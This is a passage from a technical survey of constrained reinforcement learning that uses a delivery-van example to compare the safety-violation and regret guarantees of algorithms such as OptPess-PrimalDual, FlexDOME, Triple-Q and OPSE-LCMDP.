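The known safe policy has a gap ξ. Some other policy, which the agent does not know, may have a larger one. Call the largest gap that any policy achieves ξ_max. Suppose the van's owner can vouch only for a policy that costs 2.9, so ξ is 0.1, while the main road costs 1 but nobody has tested it, so ξ_max is 2. In DOPE+ the regret is proportional to 1/ξ = 10 for the whole of training. Zuo and Stradi designed MA-OPS to find a policy with a wider gap first and use it as the safe policy from then on:

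1. The agent calculates the largest gap that is possible given the data so far, and a policy that would achieve it.
2. It calculates the smallest gap that this policy could have.
3. If that smallest gap, or the gap of the known policy, is at least half of the largest possible one, the search ends and the agent adopts the policy in question.
4. Otherwise it tosses the weighted coin, tries the new policy when the coin allows and updates its estimates.

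The safe policy has a known cost of 2.9 and the new policy has a pessimistic cost of 10, so at first the van tries the new policy on only one day in 71. The search takes on the order of H⁴S²A/(ξ·ξ_max) episodes, or 2.5 million days for the van, a number that hardly depends on K. Afterwards the √K term has a factor of 1/ξ_max, which for the van is a factor of 0.5 instead of 10. With high probability, every policy played along the way is within budget. Leaving out H, S and A, the regret is of order √K/ξ_max + 1/(ξ·ξ_max).

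They also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better in these respects. Their proof for the √K/ξ_max term formalizes the argument about the van's choice between costs of 0.5 and 0.505. The term depends on ξ_max because the agent has to mix in less of the available alternatives when they are safer.

The other term comes from a case where the agent has two untested actions, one with the gap ξ_max and the other well over budget, and does not know which is which. If the known policy has a small gap, the agent can try them only rarely. With a known gap of 0.01 and a possible gap of 0.1, it can try the two actions on at most one day in six in total, and it needs on the order of 1,000 days to learn which is safe.

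So some factor of this kind is unavoidable, but the safest policy's gap is what matters in the long run, not the gap of the policy the agent knows. Zuo and Stradi designed MA-OPS for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the problems in their lower bound have fixed rewards, so the result also applies to DOPE and DOPE+.

Their hard problems have a single step and three actions, so the proof does not show how the factor should combine with H and S. The leading term has H³ for MA-OPS and H^2.5 for DOPE+, and both have a factor of S, while the unconstrained lower bound has √S. It remains open whether one algorithm can have the best dependence on the gap, the episode length and the number of states together.

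## OptPess-PrimalDual and FlexDOME: when no safe policy is known

OptPess-LP, DOPE and MA-OPS all start with a policy known to be safe. When no such policy is known, as in the example of the two untried routes, safety can't be guaranteed from the first day. The agent has to find a safe policy by trying policies, some of which will exceed the cost limit.

An algorithm can still limit the total excess. OptCMDP limits it to the order of √K, which keeps growing as training continues. A constant limit would be better, because it would stay the same even if the agent trained ten times as long. Liu and colleagues prove a constant limit for OptPess-PrimalDual, which they published alongside OptPess-LP. The algorithm needs c⁰, the expected cost of a safe policy, but not the policy itself. The van's software must be given the information that some way of driving the round averages 1 hard braking a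 day, but not which way.

### A tightened budget and a price on cost

OptPess-PrimalDual penalizes cost, as OptDual-CMDP does, and is just as optimistic about the cost of each action. It subtracts 51 margins from every average cost, whereas OptPess-LP adds 51. It is pessimistic only in that it subtracts a single amount, ε, from the budget. On day k the van's target cost is 3 − ε instead of 3, and ε shrinks as k grows.

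Each day, the software does the following:

1. It raises every average reward and lowers every average cost by 51 margins.
2. It uses backward induction to find the policy with the highest reward minus price times cost. The price is λ / (ξH√k), or λ / (20√k) for the van.
3. It adds the policy's optimistic cost to λ, adds ε and subtracts the budget τ. If λ would fall below zero, the software sets it to zero.
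4. The van drives the policy, and the software updates its counts.

The amount taken off the budget is

ε = 5H²√(S³A) · (L + 1) / √(kL), where L = ln(16S²AHk/δ).

With δ = 0.01, this is about 31,000 on the van's first day. No policy can meet a budget of minus 31,000, so a linear program would have no solution. Backward induction still finds the best policy at any price, however high, so the algorithm can always choose a policy. But the price is about 1,100 units of reward per unit of cost on the second day, when the right price is 5/6, and about 4,000 after a million days.

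At such prices reward hardly matters, and the van looks for the policy with the lowest optimistic cost. This eventually leads it to the main road, but only after it has tried the shortcut often, because the software subtracts 51 margins from the shortcut's estimated cost. In a run of a million days with the districts in a fixed order, the van would take ten shortcuts on roughly 90,000 days and the main road on the rest.

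### How the margins cancel the errors

The proof is a piece of bookkeeping on λ. Each day λ changes by at least the optimistic cost plus ε minus τ. Adding up all K days and rearranging gives a limit on the total optimistic cost above budget, which is the final λ minus the sum of all the margins ε. The true cost differs from the optimistic cost by a forecasting error, so

net violation ≤ (sum of forecasting errors) + (final λ) − (sum of margins).

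All three terms grow like √K, and Liu and colleagues chose the margins so that their sum eventually exceeds the other two terms combined. Let U stand for H²√(S³AKL), with L taken on the last day. The forecasting errors add up to at most 8U, apart from logarithmic terms, and the margins add up to about 10U for any K. The unusual formula for ε is the rate at which 10U grows from day to day. The part of λ that grows with K is 8H²√K, which for the van is less than a tenth of U after a million days.

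The margins therefore exceed the errors by nearly 2U, and the bound on net violation is the fixed amount that remains from early training.

The tightened budget also reduces reward. Mixing the best safe policy with a strictly safe one, with weight ε/ξ on the strictly safe policy, satisfies the tightened budget and loses at most Hε/ξ in reward. Adding up this loss over the run gives regret of order (H³/ξ)√(S³AK), the same leading term as for OptPess-LP.

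### When the margin reaches half the gap

The limit on λ holds only once ε has fallen to half the safety gap, which is 1 for the van. From then on, some policy meets the tightened budget with a margin. With the paper's constants and δ = 0.01, ε takes about 2.3 billion days, or more than six million years, to fall that far.

The proof allows the van to exceed its budget by the maximum of 7 on each of those 2.3 billion days, or 16 billion in all, and adds 4.5 billion for the margins. The bound does not grow with K, but it is too large to be useful over the working life of any van. Without constants and logarithms, the 2.3 billion days fall to 625,000 and the bound on net violation to about 5.6 million. OptCMDP's bound of 707√K on strong violation is smaller than that for the first 63 million days.

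The bound greatly overstates how much the van would exceed its budget. In the million-day run, the average cost is about 1.55, well under the budget of 3, so the net violation is zero. The strong violation is about 370,000, because the van went 4 over budget on about 90,000 days.

The van mostly loses reward. The software adds to λ every day while the tightened budget is out of reach, and it has to work off that total before the penalty can fall. The penalty falls after about two billion days, close to the time when ε reaches half the gap. Until then the van stays almost entirely on the main road and earns 5 a day instead of 6.67. A practitioner would have to shrink the margin to make the algorithm useful, and the proof would then no longer apply.

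### What "zero violation" adds up in Triple-Q

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar margin and report zero constraint violation without a known safe policy. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, is model-free, so it does not estimate where actions lead. It keeps a table of estimated future reward, a table of estimated future utility (the quantity for which the constraint sets a minimum) and a number called the virtual queue, which plays the same role as λ. For the van, each table has 100 numbers, while a model-based algorithm would also need 500 transition frequencies.

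At each step the agent takes the action that maximizes the reward estimate plus the queue-weighted utility estimate. It updates the queue only once every K^0.6 episodes, so that the estimates can settle under one weight before the weight changes. The algorithm does not require c⁰ or the gap as input.

The "zero" refers to net violation. Wei and colleagues define violation as the expected sum, over all K episodes, of the required utility minus the utility the agent achieved. They prove that this sum is at most zero, and that without the expectation it is at most zero with high probability. An agent may therefore break its constraint for a long time and still have zero violation by the end.

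The result also needs a very long run, because the margin must again be at most half the gap. Triple-Q uses a fixed margin that depends on K. On the van's round, it would be about 150 million for a run of a million days, and it would fall to half the gap only in a run of more than 10⁵³ days. Regret is of order K^0.8, compared with √K for OptPess-PrimalDual, and Wei and colleagues left open whether a model-free algorithm can do better.

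### Why this accounting fails for strong violation

Suppose that the van's software has learned everything except the exact price and repeats the earlier cycle between days of ten shortcuts and days on the main road. A margin of 0.1 lowers the target cost from 3 to 2.9. The share of shortcut days falls from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, and the net violation after 10,000 days is −1,000. But each shortcut day is still 4 over budget, so the margin reduces the strong violation only from about 13,300 to about 12,700.

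To limit strong violation, an algorithm has to stop the swings themselves. Efroni and colleagues left open whether Lagrangian methods could do this, and Zuo and colleagues trace the progress since. An early method by Müller and others (2023) had strong violation of order √K but needed a known safe policy. Their *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) dropped that requirement and bounded both strong regret and strong violation at order K^0.93. A method Kitamura and others published the same year reached K^(6/7).

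Both rates are only slightly better than no guarantee. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, K^0.93 is 380,000 and K^(6/7) is 139,000, so the bounds still allow an average excess of 0.38 or 0.14 per episode.

In 2025, Stradi and others, and separately Zhu and others, reduced both quantities to √K. Their convergence guarantees apply only to the average of the policies played in training, so they don't ensure a good policy for someone who stops training and keeps the last one. The average of the van's three-day cycle is an excellent policy, but the van may be taking ten shortcuts on any given day.

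### Regularisation steadies the price

FlexDOME (Zuo et al., 2026) keeps the shrinking margin and adds two regularising terms. The first gives the agent a small bonus for randomising, measured by the entropy of its choices, so that its policy changes smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier. The second pulls the multiplier towards zero, which damps its movements. On day k, both terms have weight w = k^(−1/6), which shrinks over time.

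In the van example, w is 0.1 on day one million. Without the entropy bonus, the van switches from ten shortcuts to none when the Lagrange multiplier rises past 5/6. With the bonus, it takes the shortcut on half its legs when the multiplier is 5/6, and on 35 per cent when it is 0.1 higher. The bonus therefore allows the van to follow the same moderate policy every day at a fixed value of the multiplier.

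That policy is slightly wrong because the pull on the price changes the problem the software solves, letting the cost settle above the budget by w times the price. With the van's true rewards and costs, the price settles at 0.94 and the expected cost at 3.09. Every day is then 0.09 over budget, so the strong violation would keep growing. A margin of 0.1 lowers the expected cost to 2.995 and gives a reward of 6.66, almost that of the best safe policy.

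In each episode, FlexDOME does the following:

1. It makes optimistic estimates of reward and cost, and estimates the transitions by the observed frequencies.
2. It evaluates the current policy with these estimates, truncating impossible totals.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The value combines reward, priced cost and the entropy bonus.
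4. It raises the price if the policy's estimated cost is above the tightened budget and lowers it otherwise, shrinks it slightly towards zero and keeps it between 0 and 4H/ξ, which is 20 for the van.

FlexDOME does not require a linear program at any step or a known safe policy. However, its cap on the dual variable depends on the gap ξ, so the designer must have some idea of how large ξ is.

### A margin that exceeds the error in every episode

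OptPess-PrimalDual only needs its margins to exceed its errors in total across episodes. FlexDOME needs the margin to exceed the error in every episode, because staying below the cost limit in a later episode does not cancel an earlier violation. Zuo and colleagues bound the violation in each episode by the learning error plus the regularisation error minus the margin, or by zero if that is negative. The policy is therefore safe once the margin exceeds the sum of the two errors.

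The learning error has three parts, so there are four sources of error in all. The proof compares how fast each one shrinks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Source of error | Rate | Fall between day 1 and day 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the wrong policy and price | k^(−1/2) | 1,000 times |
| Taking updates of finite size | k^(−1/3) | 100 times |
| Estimating rewards, costs and transitions | k^(−1/6) | 10 times |
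| Regularisation | k^(−1/6) | 10 times |
| The margin itself | k^(−1/6) | 10 times |

The first two errors shrink faster than the margin, so the margin eventually exceeds them. The last two shrink at the same rate as the margin, so it has to start out larger and include a logarithmic factor that covers the estimation error. After some fixed day, the margin is larger than everything else and the agent stops exceeding its budget. The total strong violation is therefore near-constant, meaning constant apart from logarithmic factors.

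Each day the agent gives up reward in proportion to the margin. This loss shrinks like k^(−1/6), so regret over K days adds up to order K^(5/6). The table compares the guarantees of the methods that need no known safe policy.

| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Policy that converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and others, 2024 | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | The last |
| Kitamura and others, 2024 | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | The last |
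| Stradi and others; Zhu and others, 2025 | √K | √K | The average |
| FlexDOME, 2026 | K^(5/6) | Near-constant | The last |

Zuo and colleagues say that changing the margin's schedule would not be enough to reach √K. Weaker regularisation would reduce the bias but slow the policy's approach to its target. They derived the exponents by balancing these two effects.

They also prove that if the update size, regularisation and margin are fixed for a target accuracy e, the final policy after about 1/e⁴ episodes has a reward within the order of e of the best and no violation. Halving e therefore takes about 16 times as many episodes.

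The constants are again a problem. The proof multiplies w by 4H/ξ = 20 to cover the worst-case regularisation error, because the dual variable could be that large. On day one million, the margin for this error alone is therefore 2, the van's entire safety gap, when 0.1 would have been enough. The margin shrinks like k^(−1/6), so it takes 64 times as many days to halve and reaches 1 only on day 64 million.

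The full margin in the theorem is larger. Its coefficient includes a constant that depends on S, A and H, but Zuo and colleagues do not specify it in their main text. Even if that constant were 1, the margin would take about 650 trillion days to fall to half the van's gap, compared with 2.3 billion days for OptPess-PrimalDual.

### Experiments with a much smaller margin

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one constraint, built so that reward and constraint conflict. They compared it with an ordinary primal-dual method and with Kitamura and others' 2024 method, averaging results over five runs.

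In one set of tests, the agent had to learn the constraint's threshold from noisy observations. FlexDOME was the only method whose violation stayed near zero in each episode, so its total strong violation levelled off. The other two methods oscillated, and their totals kept growing. With a fixed threshold, the safety ranking was the same, but FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than the method of Kitamura and others. FlexDOME also oscillated when its regularisation was removed.

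These runs used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theory prescribes, to make the algorithm less cautious and speed up its convergence. They support the mechanism of combining a stabilized dual variable with a small margin, but they don't test the guarantee. They also suggest that the proof's worst case is far from typical, at least in small random problems.

### When the budget itself is uncertain

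The noisy thresholds in those tests come from *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025). Zuo and He consider settings where the agent does not know its limits, such as a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic rules or a trial of a new drug whose safe dose is unknown. The agent sees a noisy reading of the threshold at each step and has to estimate it while learning everything else.

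The SPOT algorithm averages the readings from a recent share of the training days, such as the latest half. This window grows as training continues, so the estimate becomes more accurate, but old readings eventually drop out. SPOT then puts a margin around the average to form an interval. The pessimistic version uses the stricter end of the interval as the threshold and goes over budget less, while the optimistic version uses the looser end and can earn more.

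For the van, with a million days and δ of 0.01, the margin on a threshold estimate is about 0.96 after 10,000 visits to the same leg, district and action. At the start the margin is 10, its maximum, and the pessimistic budget is negative. The pessimistic version relies on some policy strictly satisfying the tighter threshold, which no policy can do that early.

Both versions have regret and violation of order √K, the same as primal-dual methods with a known threshold. This is net violation, where episodes under the threshold offset those over it, so even the pessimistic version may exceed the threshold in many episodes. The theorem on the estimates also bounds their error relative to a fixed average threshold, although Zuo and He want the method to track changing thresholds. FlexDOME's near-constant bound on strong violation also covers noisy thresholds with a fixed average. FlexDOME has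 one threshold per constraint for all states and actions, so it can use every reading to estimate that threshold. In the experiments, it did almost as well as a version given the true threshold.

### Finding a safe policy first

A more direct approach is to look for a safe policy in the early episodes, accept the violations this involves, and then run an algorithm that requires such a policy. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) do this in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Their algorithm CV-OPS searches for a strictly safe policy and then uses it to run S-OPS, which makes a weighted random choice between a promising policy and a safe one. Li and colleagues take the same approach in their 2026 paper on agents with several rewards.

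Their search phase uses two learners. One looks for a policy with a low cost, and the other decides which constraint the first should concentrate on. If the van had limits on both hard braking and fuel, the second learner would shift weight to whichever one the first learner was doing worse on. With only the hard-braking limit, the second learner has nothing to choose, and the van spends the phase learning to brake hard as little as possible.

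Every day the software adds the unused part of the budget to a running total. A day with 1 hard braking adds 2, and a day with 7 subtracts 4. The phase ends when the total is clearly larger than chance and the learners' errors could explain. This takes on the order of (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ξ² days, where n is the number of constraints and ξ is now the largest gap that any policy achieves. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 125,000 days for the van, compared with 625,000 for OptPess-PrimalDual.

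The resulting safe policy is a lottery in which, each day it is used, the van picks one of the past 125,000 days at random and repeats that day's policy. The software also computes a conservative estimate of the lottery's gap. If the van averaged 1.5 hard brakings over the phase, the average unused budget is 1.5, and subtracting about 0.45 to allow for chance gives an estimate of 1.05. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this estimate is no larger than the lottery's true gap and at least half the largest possible gap. The lottery may still draw a day of ten shortcuts from the start of the phase, so the policy is safe only in expected cost.

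Afterwards, with high probability, every policy is within budget, and the total strong violation is at most 10 per day of the search, or about 1.25 million for the van. The final policy is also safe, and its distance from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

This approach compares well with FlexDOME. Zuo and colleagues credit the earlier method of Stradi and colleagues with near-constant strong violation and √K regret, but the latter is ordinary regret, not strong regret. The distinction matters little if the reward distribution stays fixed throughout training. A policy within budget cannot earn more than the best safe policy, so after the search phase no episode has a gain that could offset losses in others. Strong regret is then also of order √K, plus a constant for the search phase, compared with K^(5/6) for FlexDOME. FlexDOME's advantages are that it needs no separate phase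 and makes a simple update in each episode, whereas the method of Li and colleagues solves a convex program for each policy it updates.

Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes that a strictly safe policy exists and that the transitions and average costs stay the same throughout training. They also assume, rather than prove, that the first learner's regret bound holds at every moment of the search, and suggest using an existing algorithm that restarts with longer and longer horizons for this purpose. The stopping rule contains a constant that must be "sufficiently large", but they do not specify its value, so anyone who implements the method must choose it. If the value is too small, the search could end before the software can confirm any gap.

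The run must also be longer than the search phase, whose length depends on the largest gap. The agent does not know this gap at the start, so nobody can check the condition in advance. If the largest gap on the van's round were 0.1 instead of 2, the search would take 400 times as long, about 50 million days, and a run of a million days would end before the van had a policy it could rely on.

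## Learning a safe final policy with unsafe training allowed

Li and colleagues' search phase allows some over-budget days so that later ones can be safe. If nothing in training does harm, a designer can treat the whole run as a search and judge it only by the policy it returns. The relevant measure is then the sample complexity, the number of episodes the agent needs before it can return a good policy.

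They use two standards, both with an error tolerance ε. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy must earn within ε of what the best safe policy earns and may exceed the budget by up to ε. Strict feasibility has the same reward condition but allows no excess. With ε = 0.1, the van's final policy must earn at least 6.57 a day under either standard. It may cost up to 3.1 under the relaxed standard and 3 under the strict one.

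Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for relaxed feasibility and about SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility. Here ξ is the largest safety gap that any policy achieves, which is 2 for the van. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for the van come to 1 million days for relaxed feasibility and 25 million for strict feasibility.

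### Planning with a shifted budget

The agent starts out knowing the reward and cost of every action, and learns only where actions lead. It needs no safe policy, although for strict feasibility it must know ξ. Each day the van's software does the following:

1. It updates its transition estimates only if the number of visits to some combination of leg, district and action has doubled since the last update.
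2. It adds a bonus to each reward and subtracts one from each cost, using variance-based bonuses like those of DOPE+.
3. It shifts the budget. Under relaxed feasibility it adds ε/2, which gives 3.05. Under strict feasibility it subtracts ξε/(2H), which gives 2.99.
4. It looks for the right multiplier λ inside its own model. Starting from zero, it finds the best policy for the current λ by backward induction, moves λ up or down according to that policy's optimistic cost, rounds it to a point on a fine grid, and repeats.
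5. The van picks one of the policies from step 4 at random and drives it.

After K days, the algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of the K daily policies at random each time the van sets out. The swings in λ happen during planning, whereas OptDual-CMDP adjusts λ in a similar way but only once a day, so the van has to drive the policy from every swing. Planning takes a lot of computation, on the order of H⁴/ε⁴, or 100 million, rounds of step 4 for each relaxed plan.

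Steps 1 and 4 save a factor of S. OptPess-LP and DOPE guard against an error in the probability of each next district separately, because the same data determine both the probabilities and the plan. If the plan for the rest of the day did not depend on the data for the current leg, the software would only have to estimate one average. Backward induction ensures this independence by settling the later legs first. Adding a budget removes the independence, but fixing λ restores it. With the grid, the proof only has to cover a finite number of values of λ, and the doubling rule limits the van to about 2,000 model updates in a million days.

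### Why strict feasibility costs 25 times as much

Over K days, the average error in the forecasts of reward and cost is about √(SAH³/K). Relaxed feasibility allows an error of ε in both, and setting the average error equal to ε gives K ≈ SAH³/ε².

Under strict feasibility, the amount Δ taken off the budget must cover the error in the cost forecast. As in OptPess-PrimalDual, this loses up to ΔH/ξ in reward. To keep the loss within ε, Δ can be at most εξ/H, which is 0.02 for the van. The cost forecast must therefore be five times as accurate as before, which takes 25 times as many days.

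*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) obtains its strict bound from its relaxed one by this same substitution of εξ/H for ε. For problems that never end, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the budget in proportion to εξ, which adds a factor of 1/ξ² to its sample bound.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give a small example of why the accuracy matters. In the van's units, one route earns 10 and costs 5, and another earns nothing and costs 1. The best policy for a budget of 3 takes each on half the days and earns 5. The software's estimate of the second route's cost may be wrong by 0.1 in either direction:

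- If the estimate is too high, the software takes the second route on 51.3 per cent of days and earns 4.87.
- If it is too low, the software takes that route on 48.8 per cent of days. It earns 5.12, but at a true cost of 3.05.

The second outcome is acceptable under relaxed feasibility but not under strict feasibility. To rule it out, the software has to err towards the first, which loses more reward as the gap shrinks. If the routes cost 3.2 and 2.8 instead, an overestimate of 0.1 would lose 1.67 in reward.

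The relaxed bound does not contain ξ, because adding ε/2 to the budget creates a gap of at least ε/2 even when the original problem has almost none. This gap limits how large λ can become.

The factor of 25 is a worst case. It comes from the bound H/ξ = 5 on the reward lost per unit of budget, but the van actually loses 5/6 per unit. A designer who knew this could reduce the budget by 0.12, losing 0.1 in reward, and would need no more accuracy than relaxed feasibility requires.

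### The lower bounds

The lower bound for learning without a budget is of order SAH³/ε². It also holds with a budget, and the relaxed result matches it up to logarithmic factors. When small violations are allowed, the constraint therefore adds almost nothing to the amount of data needed.

Vaswani and colleagues prove the lower bound for strict feasibility. Their agent has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about, so the agent can learn about a district without traveling there. Their problems go on forever, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H.

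Their proof uses a base problem and SA variants, each of which slightly changes the probability that one action in one state leaves the agent in that state. An agent that must return a strictly safe and nearly optimal policy has to tell these problems apart, which requires testing every action in every state. This takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ξ²) samples, and their algorithm matches this bound.

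An agent with a simulator can imitate any agent that learns by driving, by simulating its days leg by leg. Liu, Li and Yang therefore argue that the lower bound for simulators also applies to driving, and that their strict result is the best possible up to logarithms. They state the translation from discounted problems to ten-leg days without proving it. The units also differ, since Vaswani and colleagues count single simulated steps rather than whole episodes. A problem with separate probabilities for each leg has H times as many to learn, but each episode supplies H steps, so the two factors of H should cancel.

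### What happens during training

Neither standard restricts training. The software is optimistic about cost, like OptCMDP, so the van begins by taking whatever shortcuts look promising.

In the relaxed case, the bound on net violation over the million days is about 100,000, or 0.1 a day. In the strict case, forecasting errors can add up to about 500,000 over the 25 million days, but the tighter budget offsets about that much, so the net violation is zero by the end. It would still be zero if the van exceeded its budget by the maximum of 7 on 70,000 days and made up for it on the others. Liu, Li and Yang cite collisions during the training of self-driving cars as a reason for their work, but a bound on net violation protects only weakly against them.

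Other ways of finding a safe final policy can lead to more violation during training. A van that chose its road by coin toss on every leg would average 4 hard brakings a day. After 25 million days its net violation would be 25 million, but an excellent safe policy could still be computed from the data.

An algorithm can be designed to limit both kinds of harm. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes one that first prunes the set of candidate policies, then refines the weights of a mixture, and finally plays a mixture with zero violation when K is large enough. With a small change, its strong violation over the whole run is of order √K. The required K is large, because the stated limit on the length of the pruning phase exceeds the whole run unless the van drives for at least about 24 million days.

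### Turning one guarantee into another

Many results about training also imply results about a final policy, because a mixture of the policies used in training has their average cost and reward.

| Proved for training | Mixture of all K policies | Last policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Every-episode safety and regret R | Safe, and within R/K of the best reward | Safe, but may earn little |
| Strong violation V | At most V/K over budget, and few of its policies are far over | No guarantee |
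| Net violation V | At most V/K over budget, but many of its policies may be far over | No guarantee |

The first row covers strict feasibility. The leading term of DOPE+'s regret is about 1,100√K for the van, so the mixture comes within 0.1 of the best reward after about 125 million days, S = 5 times the figure for Liu, Li and Yang. Every one of those days is safe, but DOPE+ needs a known safe policy. The second row covers relaxed feasibility, which OptCMDP reaches after about 50 million days, compared with 1 million.

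If Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound on the number of episodes still holds for an agent that knows a safe policy, a case they do not consider, then the first row also gives a lower bound on regret. An algorithm that is safe in every episode and has regret well below (H^2.5/ξ)√(SAK) would yield a strictly safe policy in fewer episodes than their bound allows. DOPE+ would therefore be within a factor of √S of the best possible regret when the known safe policy is also the safest one.

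In the third row, the last policy has no guarantee because training may stop on a shortcut day of the van's three-day cycle.

Training that produces a safe final policy may itself be unsafe, but an agent can limit the total violation over K episodes by training for M episodes and playing the resulting policy for the rest. The later episodes are all safe, so the total violation is at most 7M. The agent loses about 10M in reward during training, plus an error of order 1/√M in each later episode. Choosing M of order K^(2/3) makes both regret and strong violation of order K^(2/3), which is worse than the √K of algorithms that keep learning.

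### Can a mixture be deployed?

Like the lottery of Li and colleagues, a mixture is safe only on average, so an owner who drew one policy from it and installed it permanently might get an unsafe one. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the agent must store every policy it has played. The doubling rule reduces this storage for Liu, Li and Yang, because the daily plan changes only when the model does.

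Computing the single policy that has the same visit frequencies as the mixture requires the true transition probabilities. Averaging the policies' action probabilities is not a substitute, as *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) explains. Suppose the only dangerous road in town is the shortcut out of the harbour. One policy always drives to the harbour and leaves by the main road. The other never goes there, but would take the shortcut if it did. Both policies are safe, and so is a mixture of them. But a policy with their average action probabilities reaches the harbour on half the days and takes the shortcut on half of those.

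The alternative is an algorithm with a guarantee for its last policy, such as FlexDOME. Lu and colleagues add regularising terms to stabilise the policy and λ, and their simplest method needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ policy updates. A version that starts from a carefully computed first policy needs 1/ε^3.5, or about 3,200 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. They list 1/ε¹⁰ for the method of Müller and others. These figures count policy updates, not episodes of data, so they are not comparable with the van's million days.

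### In a simulator and on the street

A van that trains in a simulator of its city needs only its final policy to be safe, because unsafe training there endangers nobody. At a thousand simulated days a second, a million days take 17 minutes and 25 million take about seven hours. However, the guarantee covers only the simulated city. If the shortcut's true probability of hard braking were 0.75 and the simulator used 0.7, the best policy in the simulator would have a cost of 3.17 on the real round. Strict feasibility lowers the budget by 0.01 to cover errors from limited data, which is too little to cover that error in the simulator.

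Final-policy safety is not enough for vans that learn on real streets, because their driving during training also puts pedestrians at risk. A fleet of a thousand vans could collect a million days of driving in under three years, and the relaxed guarantee would allow it about 100,000 more hard brakings than its budget in that time.

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, show that such a fleet could be safe both during training and afterward if it started with a known safe policy. Their agent explores without any reward. In each episode, it picks the policy whose outcome its model predicts least reliably, among those whose pessimistic cost estimate fits the budget. It stops exploring when even that prediction is accurate enough. It can then compute a safe, nearly optimal policy for any reward and any new budget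 that leaves some slack. With high probability, every exploration episode is also safe, and the agent needs as many episodes as the best comparable methods without a safety constraint, up to constant factors.

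## OPSE-LCMDP: problems with very many states

Apart from the bandit methods, the algorithms so far are tabular, meaning they make a separate estimate for each combination of leg, state and action. That works for a van with five districts. A real van's software would also account for traffic, weather and roadworks, and if there were 2,000 combinations of these conditions for each district, S would be 10,000.

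In a million days, the van would then visit each of the 20,000 combinations of state and action on a given leg only 50 times on average. The regret bounds grow too. The leading term for DOPE+ is proportional to S, so its bound would take about 50 billion days to become informative, compared with 12,500 days for five districts. Computation is also a problem, because the van would have to solve a linear program every morning, with 200,000 unknowns in OptPess-LP and 2 billion in DOPE.

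### Describing states by their features

A linear CMDP avoids this problem by extending the linear bandit's features to also model where actions lead. Each state-action pair has a list of d features, φ(s, a), which the agent knows. The reward, the cost and the probability of each possible next state are all weighted sums of these features.

Suppose every road is a mix of three kinds of driving, on quiet streets, busy streets and streets near schools. In one state, the shortcut might be 50 per cent quiet, 30 per cent busy and 20 per cent near schools, so its features are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the probability of hard braking is 0, 0.2 and 0.6 on the three kinds, the shortcut's cost is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18. Each kind of driving also has its own list of probabilities for the 10,000 next states, and the shortcut's list is the weighted average of the three.

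The condition on next states matters most, because it makes every policy's future cost a weighted sum of features too. If the average cost of the rest of the day is 0.5 after quiet driving, 1 after busy driving and 2 after driving near schools, then it is 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.95 after this shortcut. The software therefore has to estimate three numbers for each leg instead of 20,000.

The algorithm finds the weights by regression, using the features of past choices and the estimated value of the states that followed. The margin for a choice with features φ is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past choices on that leg. After 100 trips on each pure kind of driving, the margin for the blend (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 0.06, even if the van has never been in that state. The algorithm multiplies this margin by a constant of order dH, where dH is 30 for the van.

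A tabular problem is the special case with one feature for each combination of state and action, so d = SA.

### A softmax policy with one adjustable number

OPSE-LCMDP (optimistic-pessimistic softmax exploration for linear CMDPs) is the main algorithm in the 2025 paper by Kitamura and colleagues. They present it as the first method for linear CMDPs that has √K regret, is safe in every episode, and requires an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of states.

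As in Triple-Q, the constraint is a minimum on utility. For the van, utility can be the number of legs without hard braking, which must average at least 7 out of 10. The main road averages 9, so the safety gap ξ is still 2.

For each possible action, the software estimates three totals for the rest of the day:

- The optimistic reward is the estimated reward plus margins.
- The pessimistic utility is the estimated utility minus margins.
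- The uncertainty term adds up the margins that the van is likely to meet, with a weight of order dH²/ξ, or 150 for the van.

The uncertainty term compensates for pessimism, as the enlarged reward bonus does in OPLB-SP. It has to be separate in this design because the software clips each estimate to the range of possible values. A reward estimate for the last four legs cannot exceed 4, so clipping would remove most of a large bonus. Kitamura and colleagues note that a larger reward bonus with a higher ceiling could also work, but separate terms simplify the analysis.

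The software then computes a score for each action:

score = optimistic reward + uncertainty term + λ × pessimistic utility.

It chooses each action by a softmax rule, with probability proportional to exp(score/κ), where κ is a small positive number. Suppose that, compared with the main road, the shortcut's optimistic reward is 0.4 higher, its uncertainty term is 0.15 higher and its pessimistic utility is 0.7 lower. With κ = 0.1, the van's choice depends on λ as follows.

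| λ | Shortcut's score minus main road's | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 0.8 | −0.01 | 48% |
| 1 | −0.15 | 18% |
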